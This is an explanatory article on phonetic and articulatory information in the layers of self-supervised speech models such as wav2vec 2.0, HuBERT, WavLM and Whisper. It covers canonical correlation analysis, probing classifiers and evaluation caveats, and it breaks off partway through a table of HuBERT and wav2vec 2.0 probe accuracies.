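# Phonetic and articulatory feature encoding in self-supervised speech models

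## Speech sounds, the four models, and what a layer is

Self-supervised speech models are neural networks that learn from recordings of speech without transcripts or labels marking speech sounds and word boundaries. Training hides stretches of the audio, and the network learns to predict what they contain. Researchers can still use the numbers inside the trained network to work out which speech sound the speaker is making, roughly where the tongue is, who is speaking and the pitch of the voice. They can also find the depth in the network at which each of these is easiest to recover.

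Much of this work concerns three models. Facebook published wav2vec 2.0 in 2020 and HuBERT in 2021, and Microsoft published WavLM later in 2021. Studies often include OpenAI's Whisper as a contrast because, unlike the other three, it learned from transcripts.

The thesis *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?* (2025) traces interest in the phonetic side of neural networks back to 1988, when Elman and Zipser trained a network with six hidden units to label nine kinds of isolated syllable and then looked at which units responded to which sounds. According to the thesis, researchers have since explored phonetic properties more than any other property of neural speech models.

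### Phones and phonemes

The p in "pin" comes with a puff of breath and the p in "spin" does not, as UNLV's *Students understanding the complexity of language* points out. These are two phones, or speech sounds as pronounced, written [pʰ] (aspirated) and [p]. No two English words differ only in that puff, so for English speakers both sounds belong to the same phoneme, /p/. A phoneme is a category of sounds that distinguishes words in a language. Phones are written in square brackets and phonemes between slashes.

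Linguists identify phonemes by swapping one sound for another and checking whether the word changes. Mannell's *Phoneme and allophone* (2008) gives the example of "pin", "bin", "tin", "din" and "kin", which differ only in their first sound and so establish five phonemes of English. Another language may sort the same sounds differently. Thai, for example, treats voiced, plain and aspirated stops as three separate categories (Anderson, *Essentials of Linguistics*, 2018). So when a network's vectors separate [pʰ] from [p], they reflect a difference in sound. If they group [pʰ] with [p] but not with [b], they may reflect how English in particular sorts its sounds, which is a stronger claim.

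The cue that identifies a phoneme is sometimes in a neighboring sound. Mannell gives the example of "cup" and "cub" when the speaker keeps the lips closed at the end. The two closures may be identical, so that only the longer vowel before the /b/ tells the words apart.

Most of the English evidence comes from two collections of recordings. TIMIT holds about five hours of speech with detailed labels for each sound, which researchers usually merge into 39 classes. LibriSpeech holds 960 hours of audiobooks read by volunteers. Papers are inconsistent about whether the labels mark phonemes or phones. For example, *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) refers to TIMIT's "phoneme labels" in one sentence and its "phone labels" in the next. The 39 classes include only one p, so a study that uses them cannot show whether a model separates [pʰ] from [p].

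### Phonological features, and how they differ from measurements

Speakers close their lips to make both [p] and [b], but their vocal folds vibrate only for [b]. [t] and [d] differ in the same way, but speakers make them with the tongue tip against the ridge behind the upper teeth. A phonological feature is a property, such as lip closure or vocal fold vibration, that groups speech sounds.

| Phone | Voicing | Place | Nasality |
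|---|---|---|---|
| [p] | voiceless | lips | oral |
| [b] | voiced | lips | oral |
| [t] | voiceless | tongue tip | oral |
| [d] | voiced | tongue tip | oral |
| [m] | voiced | lips | nasal |

Researchers seldom fill in such a table themselves. *PanPhon* (Mortensen, Littell and colleagues, 2016) provides one that gives each of 5,395 phonetic symbols a value of plus, minus or zero on each of 21 features. Several features describe place of articulation, including labial (the lips) and coronal (the tip or blade of the tongue). [p] and [pʰ] differ only on "spread glottis", which records whether the vocal folds are apart. The table has no column for tone because it describes sounds one at a time, and tone stretches over them.

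Mortensen and colleagues call these articulatory features, which can be confused with articulatory measurements. The features in the table describe how speakers generally make a sound, so every [b] in a corpus gets a plus for voicing, even if the vocal folds did not vibrate, as sometimes happens in real speech. An articulatory measurement records the position of the tongue, lips or jaw over time while a particular person speaks. The resulting curve differs at least slightly from one [b] to the next.

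A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict some property from a frozen layer of a larger model. If the labels come from a table, a probe can score perfectly just by identifying the phone, because the phone determines all 21 values. If the labels are measured positions, identifying the phone gives at best the average position for that sound, and the probe needs other information from the layer to predict how each instance differs from that average.

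### One second of audio, step by step

*Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (Mohamed, Lee and colleagues, 2022) lists reasons that speech is harder than text for a model that has to learn without labels. Text is already divided into letters and words, but speech is a continuous signal, so there is no ready vocabulary to predict from. The signal also has thousands of measurements a second, and nothing in it marks where one unit stops and the next begins.

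wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM deal with this through nearly the same architecture. It comes in several sizes. The base size, with about 95 million weights, is the one to keep in mind here.

One second of audio sampled at 16 kHz is a list of 16,000 numbers that trace the air pressure over time. The models first pass this list through seven convolutional layers. A convolutional layer slides a short window along its input and computes a set of weighted sums (512 in these models) at each position. The first layer's window covers 10 samples and moves 5 at a time, which turns 16,000 samples into 3,199 positions. The windows of the other six layers move 2 positions at a time, so each layer roughly halves the count, to 1,599, 799, 399, 199, 99 and finally 49.

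Those 49 positions are the frames, each of which is one time step of the model's representation. Neighbouring frames are 320 samples (20 ms) apart, and each draws on 400 samples (25 ms) of sound. People usually round the count to 50 frames a second.

The model then widens each frame's vector from 512 numbers to 768 and adds information about the order of the frames, using another convolution that spans 128 frames. The vectors then pass through twelve Transformer blocks. Each block begins with self-attention, which computes a query, a key and a value vector for every frame. The dot product of one frame's query with another frame's key determines how much of the second frame's value is added to the first. Eight sets of these calculations run in parallel. A small feed-forward network then reworks each frame separately. The output has the same shape as the input, 49 vectors of 768 numbers, and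 goes on to the next block.

Each Transformer block counts as one layer. "Layer 6" means the vectors that the sixth block outputs, and "layer 0" means the input to the first block. For one second of speech, layers 1 to 12 output about 450,000 numbers (12 layers × 49 frames × 768 numbers per frame).

Attention makes probe results harder to interpret. At the end of the convolutional layers, a frame's vector depends on only 25 ms of sound, but in higher layers it can draw on the entire utterance. If a probe recovers a vowel from a frame at layer 9, the vowel may have sounded during that frame or a nearby one. The added context can also be useful. At the end of "cub", the vector for a silent closure can carry the length of the preceding vowel, which helps a listener tell "cub" from "cup".

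### Mean-pooling

A phone that lasts 120 ms covers six frames, and many analyses want one vector per phone. Mean-pooling supplies it by averaging. If $h_t$ is the vector of frame $t$ at some layer, and the phone runs from frame $a$ to frame $b$, the pooled vector is

$$\bar{h} = \frac{1}{b-a+1}\sum_{t=a}^{b} h_t .$$

Huo and Dunbar (2025), in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0*, average only the middle third of a phone, which would be two of the six frames. This avoids the edges, where one sound runs into the next. They pool all the frames in a word for words, and all the frames in an utterance for speakers.

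Averaging the vectors for a speech sound loses the order of the sound's parts unless the individual vectors already encode it. For example, a [pʰ] is silence, then a burst, then breath.

The choice can change a result. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, compared single frames with vectors pooled over whole utterances in three other networks: two speech recognisers and one that matched spoken captions to pictures. They ran every test on both the trained network and a copy with random weights. With pooled vectors, the trained network scored clearly higher. With single frames, a classifier recovered phonemes from the random copy of one network almost as well as from the trained one. This can happen because random weights scramble the signal without destroying it, and a classifier can learn to undo some of the scrambling. Chrupała and colleagues concluded that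 an untrained baseline is crucial in such work, because a high score by itself does not show that the model learned anything.

### The shared training task

Training masks a large share of the frames before they enter the Transformer, replacing each with the same learned vector. In wav2vec 2.0, 6.5% of frames start a masked run of ten frames. These runs can overlap, and together they mask about 49% of all frames, in stretches that average 299 ms. A stretch that long usually covers a whole speech sound and some of its neighbours, so the network cannot fill it in by interpolating between the frames on either side and has to use the wider context.

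Each masked frame has a pseudo-label, a training target that the system makes itself. Huo and Dunbar give a single formula for the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, which covers both wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{masked}} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(x, e_c)/\tau)}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(x, e_{c'})/\tau)}$$

- $c$ is the pseudo-label of the masked frame.
- $x$ is the model's output for that frame.
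- $e_c$ is the embedding of $c$, a vector that stands for that label, and $e_{c'}$ is the same for a candidate $c'$.
- $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity: 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for two at right angles.
- $\tau$ is the temperature, 0.1 in both models. A smaller value makes the fraction favour the closest match more sharply.
- $C$ is the set of candidates, which includes the right one.

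Suppose $C$ has 101 members. If $x$ is equally similar to all of them, the loss is $\ln 101$, about 4.6. If $x$ points along $e_c$ and is at right angles to the other hundred, the loss drops to about 0.005.

The formula has no term for phones. If the layers encode phones anyway, it is because doing so helps with the guessing task or because the layers retain that information from the input.

### How the self-supervised models differ

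wav2vec 2.0 learns its targets during training, together with the rest of the model. A quantisation module takes the unmasked output of the convolutional layers and converts each frame into a discrete code. It picks one of 320 entries from each of two codebooks, which allows 102,400 combinations. The set $C$ contains the correct code and 100 negatives, which Baevski and colleagues draw from other masked frames of the same utterance. The negatives therefore share a speaker, microphone and room with the correct code, so information about these does little to distinguish them. A second loss term, with a weight of 0.1, encourages even use of the codebook entries.

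*HuBERT* (Hsu, Bolte and colleagues, 2021) creates its targets outside training. It first describes the audio by MFCCs, a standard summary of the spectrum, here with 39 numbers per time step that include how the spectrum is changing. The k-means algorithm sorts these into 100 clusters, and the number of a frame's cluster is its pseudo-label. The model trains on these fixed labels for 250,000 steps. In the next stage, called iterative refinement, k-means runs again on layer 6 of the trained model, this time with 500 clusters, and a new model trains on the new labels for 400,000 steps. $C$ is the full list of clusters, so HuBERT needs no negatives from the utterance.

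A cluster of MFCCs only roughly corresponds to a speech sound, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge. They hypothesize that labels that are wrong in a consistent way still force the network to learn how speech unfolds over time, provided that the loss counts only masked frames. They argue that a loss on unmasked frames would merely teach the network to reproduce the k-means clustering. Huo and Dunbar retrained the model and found that the extra round of training also changes what the last layers encode.

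WavLM is trained like HuBERT, but on harder input. In *WavLM*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021) mix other audio into a fifth of the training utterances, covering less than half of each recording. The labels still come from the clean original, so the network has to follow the main speaker despite the added audio. For the base model, that audio is always another person's speech. Only the later Base+ and Large models are also trained with added noise, which is used in one mixture out of ten. Training on added noise therefore can't explain any property of the base model's layers.

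Chen and colleagues also trained a base model without the mixing. Its error at speaker diarisation, the task of marking who spoke when, rose from 4.55% to 6.03%, but its phoneme recognition error barely changed (4.84% with the mixing, 4.85% without). A change to the attention mechanism helped phoneme recognition more. WavLM adds to each attention score a learned term for the distance between the two frames, and adjusts that term by content, on the reasoning that distance matters less if one of the frames is silence. When Chen and colleagues removed this term, phoneme error rose to 5.22%.

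### Whisper

Whisper is a supervised model. Radford, Kim and colleagues trained it on 680,000 hours of internet audio with matching transcripts, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English (*Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, 2022). Its encoder processes the sound, and its decoder produces text piece by piece. Studies of speech sounds mostly look at the encoder.

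Whisper's encoder takes a spectrogram as input, which gives the energy in each of 80 frequency bands every 10 ms. Two convolutional layers halve the rate, so Whisper also has one frame per 20 ms. It is trained to predict pieces of text in ordinary spelling, so it gets no phone labels either. If its layers separate speech sounds, they do so because sounds help predict written words.

The size names are easy to confuse because Whisper uses them differently from the other three models. Whisper "small" has 12 encoder layers of 768 numbers, the same as the "base" size of the other three, while Whisper "base" has only 6 layers of 512.

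| Model | Input | Target | Training audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | waveform, partly masked | the right code among 101, from codebooks that change during training | 960 hours, LibriSpeech |
| HuBERT Base | waveform, partly masked | a fixed cluster label, 500 clusters in the second round | 960 hours, LibriSpeech |
| WavLM Base | the same, with a second voice in a fifth of utterances | a fixed cluster label of the clean audio | 960 hours, LibriSpeech |
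| Whisper small | spectrogram | text of the transcript | 680,000 hours from the internet |

Any comparison between Whisper and the other models therefore involves several differences at once. Whisper was trained with supervision, on about 700 times as much audio, and on recordings far more varied than audiobooks.

### Speech sounds as a simple test case

Interpretability research tries to work out what the numbers inside a network represent and how the network computes with them. Researchers are short of cases where they know the right answer beforehand. In *Interpreting intermediate convolutional layers of generative CNNs trained on waveforms*, Beguš and Zhou (2023) call spoken language "an ideal testing ground" and consider it more interpretable than vision, which most such studies have examined.

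Speech sounds are attractive to study partly because a small set of units can describe them. English has around 40 phonemes, and PanPhon describes several thousand sounds with 21 features. The physical causes of the contrasts are also well understood. For example, the vocal folds begin to vibrate sooner in [b] than in [p], which an instrument can confirm. Contrasts can also vary by degree. A puff of breath can be slightly longer or shorter, so an experimenter can move from one phone to another in small steps and see whether a layer's vectors change smoothly or jump. Human listeners hear such continua as discrete categories, which Beguš and Zhou give as one of their reasons for choosing speech.

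An earlier paper of the same title (Beguš and Zhou, 2021) adds that speech offers patterns of known difficulty. Whether English speakers aspirate a p, as they do in "pit" but not in "spit", depends on one neighbouring sound. Reduplication, which turns a base such as [para] into [papara] in some languages, is harder because a learner has to copy whatever the base begins with. Linguists can rank such patterns by the computing power they require, so researchers can choose how hard a test to set. Researchers can also compare models with children and brains, using existing data on how infants acquire speech and recordings of neural activity.

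However, Beguš and Zhou made this argument for a different kind of network, a generator that turns 100 random input variables into about a second of sound. A researcher can increase a single variable and follow the effect through each layer to the output. wav2vec 2.0 and its relatives have no such variables, so for them the argument rests only on the properties of speech.

Those properties can also make speech models harder to interpret. *Interpretability Techniques for Speech Models* (2025), a tutorial at the Interspeech conference, began with a talk by Chrupała on the challenges that speech data pose for interpretability. Some of the difficulties that Mohamed and colleagues describe for training also affect analysis, especially the missing boundaries and the mixing of words, voice, style and background noise in one signal. A network that solves a small problem can still be hard to understand.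 Jermyn, Templeton and colleagues, writing on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, started with networks that recognise handwritten digits because they expected these to be easier than language models, but noted that no mechanistic account existed of how even very simple ones do it.

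## Correlating layers with phones and words

Once a researcher has marked where each phone in a recording starts and ends, mean-pooling gives one labelled vector per phone at every layer. Canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which Harold Hotelling published in 1936, measures how closely the vectors and labels correspond. It has an exact solution, so it requires no classifier training and takes little compute, even for every layer of a dozen models. Most later work starts from two papers from 2021 and 2022 that used CCA. They found that the lower layers carry acoustic detail and the middle layers carry phones and then words. In some models, the last layers become more acoustic again.

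### How canonical correlation works

CCA needs numbers on both sides, so the phone labels become one-hot vectors. With three phones, [s] is (1, 0, 0), [m] is (0, 1, 0) and [i], the vowel of "see", is (0, 0, 1). Let $x$ be the layer's vector for one token of a phone and $y$ the one-hot label. A projection is a weighted sum of a vector's entries, which reduces the vector to a single number. CCA finds the weights $w$ for the layer and $s$ for the labels that make the two numbers correlate as strongly as possible across all tokens:

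$$\rho_1 = \max_{w,\,s}\ \mathrm{corr}(w^\top x,\ s^\top y)$$

It then finds a second pair of projections that correlate as strongly as possible, provided each is uncorrelated with the earlier projection of the same set. It repeats this until there are as many pairs as there are dimensions in the smaller set.

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, set out the algebra that yields all the pairs at once. Rescale each set so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance, compute the covariance between the two rescaled sets, and factorise the result by singular value decomposition:

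$$\Sigma_{xx}^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{xy}\,\Sigma_{yy}^{-1/2} = U \Lambda V$$

The $\Sigma$s are covariance matrices, and the entries on the diagonal of $\Lambda$ are the correlations $\rho_1, \rho_2, \dots$ in descending order.

Here is a case small enough to do by hand. Two speakers each say three phones, and the layer has only two dimensions.

| Phone | Speaker | Layer vector | Label projection, pair 1 | Label projection, pair 2 |
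|---|---|---|---|---|
| [s] | A | (1, 3) | 1 | −1 |
| [s] | B | (1, −5) | 1 | −1 |
| [m] | A | (−1, 3) | −1 | −1 |
| [m] | B | (−1, −5) | −1 | −1 |
| [i] | A | (0, 6) | 0 | 2 |
| [i] | B | (0, −2) | 0 | 2 |

The first coordinate depends only on the phone. Label weights of 1 for [s], −1 for [m] and 0 for [i] reproduce it exactly, so $\rho_1 = 1$. The only direction left in the layer that is uncorrelated with the first is the second coordinate, which varies mostly with the speaker, with A's values always 8 higher than B's. The label projection that correlates best with this coordinate is its average for each phone, which is −1 for [s], −1 for [m] and 2 for [i], so $\rho_2 = 1/3$.

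A plain average of the two would be 0.67. Morcos and colleagues argue against plain averages because networks don't depend on every direction of a layer equally, and some directions are little more than noise. Their projection-weighted version gives more weight to directions that account for more of the original vectors:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, z_j\rangle|$$

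$h_i$ lists the values of the $i$-th projection over all tokens, scaled to length 1, and $z_j$ lists the values of the layer's $j$-th coordinate. In the example, the second coordinate has much larger values, so the weights are 2 and about 10.4, and the score drops to 0.44. Weighting by the label side instead gives 0.64. The 2021 study of wav2vec 2.0 averaged the two directions, which would give 0.54 here. This projection-weighted average is the CCA score.

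A linear classifier would label all six tokens correctly using only the first coordinate. A CCA score of 0.54 is therefore compatible with perfect classification, so the score is not the percentage of phones that a classifier labels correctly from a layer.

### Acoustics, phones, words and back

In *Layer-Wise Analysis of a Self-Supervised Speech Representation Model*, Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021) examined three versions of wav2vec 2.0: the 12-layer Base model and two 24-layer models, one trained on the same 960 hours as Base and the other on 60,000 hours. They ran LibriSpeech recordings through each model and used an automatic aligner to divide the output into phones and words. They then pooled the frames of each phone and word, using the method Huo and Dunbar later adopted.

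They used CCA to compare the layers with continuous representations, namely the spectrum of the sound and GloVe vectors, which represent a word's meaning by the words that appear near it in written text. Phone and word labels are discrete, so for those they used mutual information. They sorted the pooled vectors into clusters (500 for phones, 5,000 for words) and measured how much knowing a token's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its label. This measure can reach at most about 3.6 with 39 phones and about 6.2 with 500 words, so only the positions of the peaks, not the heights of the curves, are comparable across properties.

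| Property | Base, 12 layers | Large, 60,000 hours, 24 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrum | last convolutional and first Transformer layers | the same, with scores above 0.75 |
| Phone identity | layers 6–7 | layer 11, and again 18–19 |
| Word identity | much the same curve as phones | layers 12–18 |
| Word meaning | layers 7–8 | layers 14–16 |

These scores are the basis for the "acoustic, phonetic, word" order. The order is less clear in the Base model, where all the properties after the acoustic ones peak within about two layers of each other. The large model separates the properties better, but its phone score has two peaks, with a dip around layers 13 to 17, where the word score is highest. Pasad and colleagues interpret the dip as the layers where the model uses the most context and keeps the least local detail. They attribute the dip to the larger training set rather than to depth,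 because the 24-layer model trained on 960 hours doesn't have one.

The word-meaning result needed a check, since words that sound alike sometimes have related meanings. Pasad and colleagues averaged each word's vectors over all its occurrences and compared the similarities between words with human judgements on 11 standard benchmarks. Layer 15 of the large model did best. It beat a baseline that only counts differing letters, which suggests that it encodes some meaning, though it fell short of vectors trained specifically to capture meaning.

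Pasad and colleagues also compared each layer with layer 0, the input to the Transformer. Similarity to layer 0 falls through the lower and middle layers, then rises again. They call this autoencoder-style behaviour, after networks that compress an input and reconstruct it. They consider it a natural result of the training task, since the codes that wav2vec 2.0 must identify come from the convolutional layers.

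The final two layers often break the trend. Researchers usually analyze the layers on complete audio, but the training loss counts only masked frames. When Pasad and colleagues masked parts of the input and analyzed only those parts, the irregularity disappeared. The phone and word scores of the last two layers also rose, while those of the other layers fell. A layer's score therefore depends partly on whether the sound was masked, and the usual procedure measures the top layers under a condition they weren't trained for.

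### Fine-tuning for speech recognition

Fine-tuning trains the model further, here on transcribed speech so that it outputs letters. Afterwards, the upper layers of wav2vec 2.0 no longer return towards the input. They change more than the lower layers do, and in the large model layers 19 to 24 all become more informative about word identity. They don't become more informative about phone identity as reliably, which makes sense because the model is trained to output letters rather than phones.

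If the top layers have to change that much, their pretrained weights may be a poor starting point. Pasad and colleagues tested this on the Base model by resetting the top one, two or three layers to random values before fine-tuning. The word error rates below are percentages on LibriSpeech's two test sets, the easier "clean" and the harder "other".

| Transcribed speech | Layers reset | Clean: standard → reset | Other: standard → reset |
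|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 3 | 49.0 → 44.1 | 56.7 → 51.8 |
| 1 hour | 1 | 20.3 → 19.8 | 29.8 → 29.3 |
| 10 hours | 1 | 11.3 → 10.9 | 20.6 → 19.4 |

Discarding the top layers' pretrained weights improved the recogniser a lot with ten minutes of data, and only slightly with more. This is better evidence than the curves alone because it comes from changing the model, not just measuring it. But it only concerns how useful those weights are as a starting point for a new task, and the top layers may still be essential to the task the model was originally trained on.

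### Eleven models compared

*Comparative Layer-Wise Analysis of Self-Supervised Speech Models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) extended the work to 11 models and switched to CCA for the phone and word labels too. The 2021 study had in effect scored its projections on the same tokens used to find them. The 2022 study split each sample of about 7,000 tokens into ten parts, eight for finding the projections, one for tuning and one for testing, and averaged nine such runs for each reported score. The vectors of a randomly initialised baseline network hardly changed from layer to layer, so the profiles of the real models come from training and not from the architecture.

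| Models | What training has them predict | Phone and word scores |
|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 (two sizes); XLSR-53, the same method on 53 languages; FaST-VGS+, which also matches speech to pictures | codes from the convolutional layers | peak in intermediate layers, drop in the highest |
| FaST-VGS | only which picture goes with the speech | the same shape |
| HuBERT and WavLM (two sizes each); AV-HuBERT, which also sees lip movements | clusters from a middle layer | concentrated in higher layers |

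The pattern is harder to explain in FaST-VGS, which isn't trained to reconstruct speech sounds. Pasad and colleagues don't settle on a reason. FaST-VGS may have inherited the pattern from wav2vec 2.0, since its training starts from that model's weights.

Later studies measured where the two curve shapes peak in base-size models. Huo and Dunbar repeated the procedure on models they trained themselves. In a HuBERT trained for the usual two rounds, the CCA score for words peaks at about 0.66 at layer 9. In models trained for a single round, whose curves match that of wav2vec 2.0, it peaks at about 0.6 at layers 6 and 7. *Neural approaches to spoken content embedding* (2023) reports a different test, which uses the distance between the vectors of two recorded words to judge whether they are the same word. The results peak around layers 9 and 10 for HuBERT and WavLM and at layer 7 for wav2vec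 2.0, within about one layer of the CCA peaks.

This picture soon became standard, and a 2022 review by Mohamed and colleagues described a peak in the intermediate layers as common across self-supervised models. The description has held up better than the explanation. Pasad and colleagues tied the two shapes to the training objective, though they already suspected that the source of the targets might matter more than the form of the loss. Huo and Dunbar have since traced HuBERT's profile to its repeated rounds of training.

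### Choosing a layer by its score

These scores can help researchers choose which layer to use for another task. Pasad and colleagues trained small prediction models on individual frozen layers of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT for five tasks: recognising phones, transcribing speech, and three tasks that require identifying what a speaker wants. The rank correlation between the layers' task performance and their CCA scores for words averaged 0.90. A common alternative is to let a task model learn a weight for every layer and choose the layers with the largest weights, but the correlation between those weights and actual performance averaged only 0.66.

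For the tasks about the speaker's intentions, the best layer was always among the top three by word score. For phone recognition and transcription, the best layer was among the top six by both phone and word score, which rules out only half the layers in a 12-layer model. In three of the four models, the best single layer beat a learned mixture of all layers at transcription by 4 to 9% (relative).

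Layers 22 and 24 of the large wav2vec 2.0 are exceptions. Their phone scores are around 0.6, yet the transcription models built on them failed to train. Pasad's thesis, *What do Speech Foundation Models Learn?*, reports another exception with LoRA, a method that adapts a model by training small added matrices while leaving the original weights unchanged. Placing these matrices in a few layers worked as well as placing them in every layer, but the best layers had no obvious connection to the CCA results.

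The height of a CCA score is also a poor basis for comparing models. Pasad, Chien and colleagues (2023), in *What Do Self-Supervised Speech Models Know About Words?*, found that models with similar CCA scores for words can differ widely in how well they distinguish recorded words. CCA can use just the directions that best match the labels, whereas the word discrimination test uses distances over the whole vector, so other information encoded in the layer interferes.

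### What the score leaves out

One-hot labels treat all phones as equally different. A layer that places [p] near [b] and far from [i] can get the same score as a layer that places the three at random, so the score doesn't measure phonological features. It also combines dozens of correlations into one number, so a drop from one layer to the next may come from a few sounds or from all of them.

The score also doesn't measure how much of a layer relates to phones. The 39 labels allow at most 38 correlated pairs, so at least 730 of the 768 dimensions in a base model have no counterpart among the labels and are left out of the average. Those dimensions could mostly encode the speaker's voice without lowering the score.

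Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, object that plain CCA ignores the scale of directions, although scale affects how networks learn. The projection weighting takes scale into account, but it has drawbacks. In the toy case, multiplying the first coordinate by 100 leaves both correlations unchanged but raises the layer-side average from 0.44 to 0.97. They also note that the weighted version, unlike plain CCA, can change when the layer's axes are rotated, even though rotation doesn't change the distances between vectors.

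They also prove that when a layer has at least as many dimensions as there are tokens, any measure that, like plain CCA, is invariant to linear transformations gives the same result whatever the vectors contain. With 700 tokens and 768 adjustable weights, for example, some projection will reproduce any labels, even shuffled ones. To avoid this, Pasad and colleagues use about ten times as many tokens as dimensions and test on held-out tokens, while *Interpreting SSL Representations for Spoof Detection* (2026), a study of WavLM, first compresses each layer to 50 dimensions. Huo and Dunbar, following Pasad's procedure, take at most 200 tokens of each phone and 15 of each word. This cap can give a rare sound as much weight as a common one, so the score isn't an average over running speech.

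Pasad, Chien and colleagues found that the single frame at a word's centre correlates with the word's identity about as well as the average over all its frames, so by the middle layers one frame already carries information from the rest of the word.

Because a word is a string of phones, a layer that encoded only a few neighbouring phones at each frame would score well on word labels without representing words as such. Huo and Dunbar (2026), in *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, tested for this by subtracting from each frame's vector the part that a regression could predict from the current phoneme and its two neighbours. Before the subtraction, a linear classifier identified words with just over 90% accuracy at the best layers, 9 and 10 in HuBERT and 7 and 8 in wav2vec 2.0. Afterwards, accuracy on words of three to six phonemes fell substantially but stayed well above what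 guessing from the three phonemes would achieve. So the peak in word accuracy reflects more than short strings of sounds, though the test doesn't show whether the remaining information is meaning, grammar or a longer string.

Finally, a peak at layer 7 marks the layer where the pooled vectors line up best with the phone labels, but it does not mean that layer 7 identifies the phone. Each layer computes its vectors entirely from those of the layer below, so the vectors of layer 6, taken together over the whole utterance, already contain everything about the phones that layer 7 has. A linear projection can still recover more from layer 7 in the frames where the phone sounded. Pasad and colleagues point out in the 2021 paper that a rise can come from attention bringing in context from other frames, and that a fall can mean the information has moved to other frames rather than been discarded.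 The steps that produced the alignment may be spread over all the layers below the peak, and later layers may or may not use it.

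## Classifiers that read phones and phonological features from each layer

To measure the share of phones that can be identified from a layer, which a CCA score doesn't give, researchers train a classifier on the layer's vectors and count its correct answers on speech it wasn't trained on. Alishahi, Barking and Chrupała (2017), in *Encoding of phonology in a recurrent neural model of grounded speech*, did this with a network that matched spoken captions to pictures, and identified phonemes best from the first two of its five recurrent layers. The same method is now standard for wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT. The scores depend on the classifier, the test speech and the labels as well as on the layer.

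### Linear and small non-linear probes

A linear probe has a weight vector $w_k$ and an offset $b_k$ for each phone $k$, and turns the resulting scores into probabilities:

$$P(k \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_k^\top h + b_k)}{\sum_j \exp(w_j^\top h + b_j)}$$

$h$ is the vector for one frame, or for one phone after mean-pooling. Training adjusts the probe's weights to raise the probability of the correct label, while the speech model stays frozen. With 768 numbers per frame and 42 labels, the probe has 32,298 trainable parameters. Its boundary between any two phones is flat.

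A flat boundary sometimes can't separate two phones that a layer distinguishes. Suppose a layer has two dimensions. The first is 1 for [b] and −1 for [p] in high voices, and the reverse in low voices. The second is 1 for high voices and −1 for low ones. Then [b] lies at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and [p] lies at (−1, 1) and (1, −1). No straight line separates the [b] points from the [p] points.

A multi-layer perceptron (MLP) can solve this. It adds a hidden layer whose units each compute a weighted sum and replace a negative result with zero. Two units are enough here. One adds the two coordinates, and the other adds them and flips the sign. Their outputs total 2 for every [b] and 0 for every [p]. Real probes are larger. Tanibata, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues*, use 256 hidden units to tell 38 phonemes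 apart, which takes about 207,000 adjustable numbers.

The choice of probe can reverse a comparison between models. *S-JEPA* (Ioannides, Kieback and colleagues, 2026) presents a six-layer speech model and compares its last layer with the last layers of HuBERT and WavLM. The table gives the percentage of LibriSpeech frames that each probe classified as the correct phoneme out of 67.

| Model | Linear probe | MLP probe |
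|---|---|---|
| WavLM Base | 86.1 | 87.5 |
| HuBERT Base | 84.8 | 86.5 |
| S-JEPA | 82.8 | 88.0 |

S-JEPA ranks last with the linear probe and first with the other. Both rankings are correct because the linear probe measures only what a weighted sum can recover. The choice of probe has mattered less for comparing layers within a single model. When Tanibata and colleagues ran both kinds of probe on a fully trained HuBERT, both did best at layer 9.

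### Test speakers and the chance level

If the same voices appear in the training and test data, a probe can learn how the layer represents each speaker's [s] without learning what the [s] sounds of different speakers share. A random split of frames is worse, because neighbouring frames are nearly identical and frames from the same vowel may end up in both sets. Splitting by speaker, as TIMIT's standard split does, avoids both problems.

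Not all studies use different speakers for training and testing. Ioannides and colleagues divide their data at random, and Huo and Dunbar, in their 2026 study of words, use five-fold cross-validation and describe no separation of speakers. Their accuracies may therefore be a little higher than they would be on unfamiliar voices. This should affect comparisons between layers less, since the classifiers for every layer use the same frames, though a layer that encodes more information about the speaker could benefit more from any overlap in speakers.

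Phonemes differ in frequency, so always answering with the most common one is a better baseline for a classifier than guessing at random. In Huo and Dunbar's data, that baseline would be right 11.6% of the time, compared with 2.4% for a random guess among 42 labels.

Many studies report macro-F1 instead of accuracy, and a macro-F1 of 0.76 is not comparable with an accuracy of 76%. The F1 of a label is the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of frames given that label that actually have it) and recall (the fraction of frames with that label that the classifier identifies). Macro-F1 averages this over all labels, so a rare phone counts as much as a common one. If the most common of 38 phones makes up 10% of the frames, a classifier that always picks it has an accuracy of 10%, but its F1 is 0.18 for that phone and 0 for the rest, which gives a macro-F1 of about 0.005.

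In *Layer-wise Linear Probing of an Encoder-free Audio-capable Language Model*, Rahul, Shruthi and colleagues (2026) probed Gemma-4-12B, a language model whose 48 layers process sound without a separate speech encoder. They used careful controls, keeping training and test speakers apart, computing the score of a constant guess, and training a second probe at every layer on randomly shuffled labels. Phone identity peaked at layer 11, with a macro-F1 of 0.646 over 57 classes, compared with 0.003 for the constant guess and about 0.015 for the shuffled labels. They also reported every layer that reached 95% of the peak, to avoid overemphasizing a single maximum.

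### Phone accuracy in HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0

Huo and Dunbar fully profiled the base models as a baseline before removing phoneme information. They trained linear probes on single frames from a LibriSpeech development set, after rescaling each dimension to mean 0 and variance 1. They call the rescaled vectors "raw" because they have not yet removed any information from them. The table gives the share of frames whose phoneme the probe identified.

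| Layer | HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Last convolutional | 0.46 | 0.51 |
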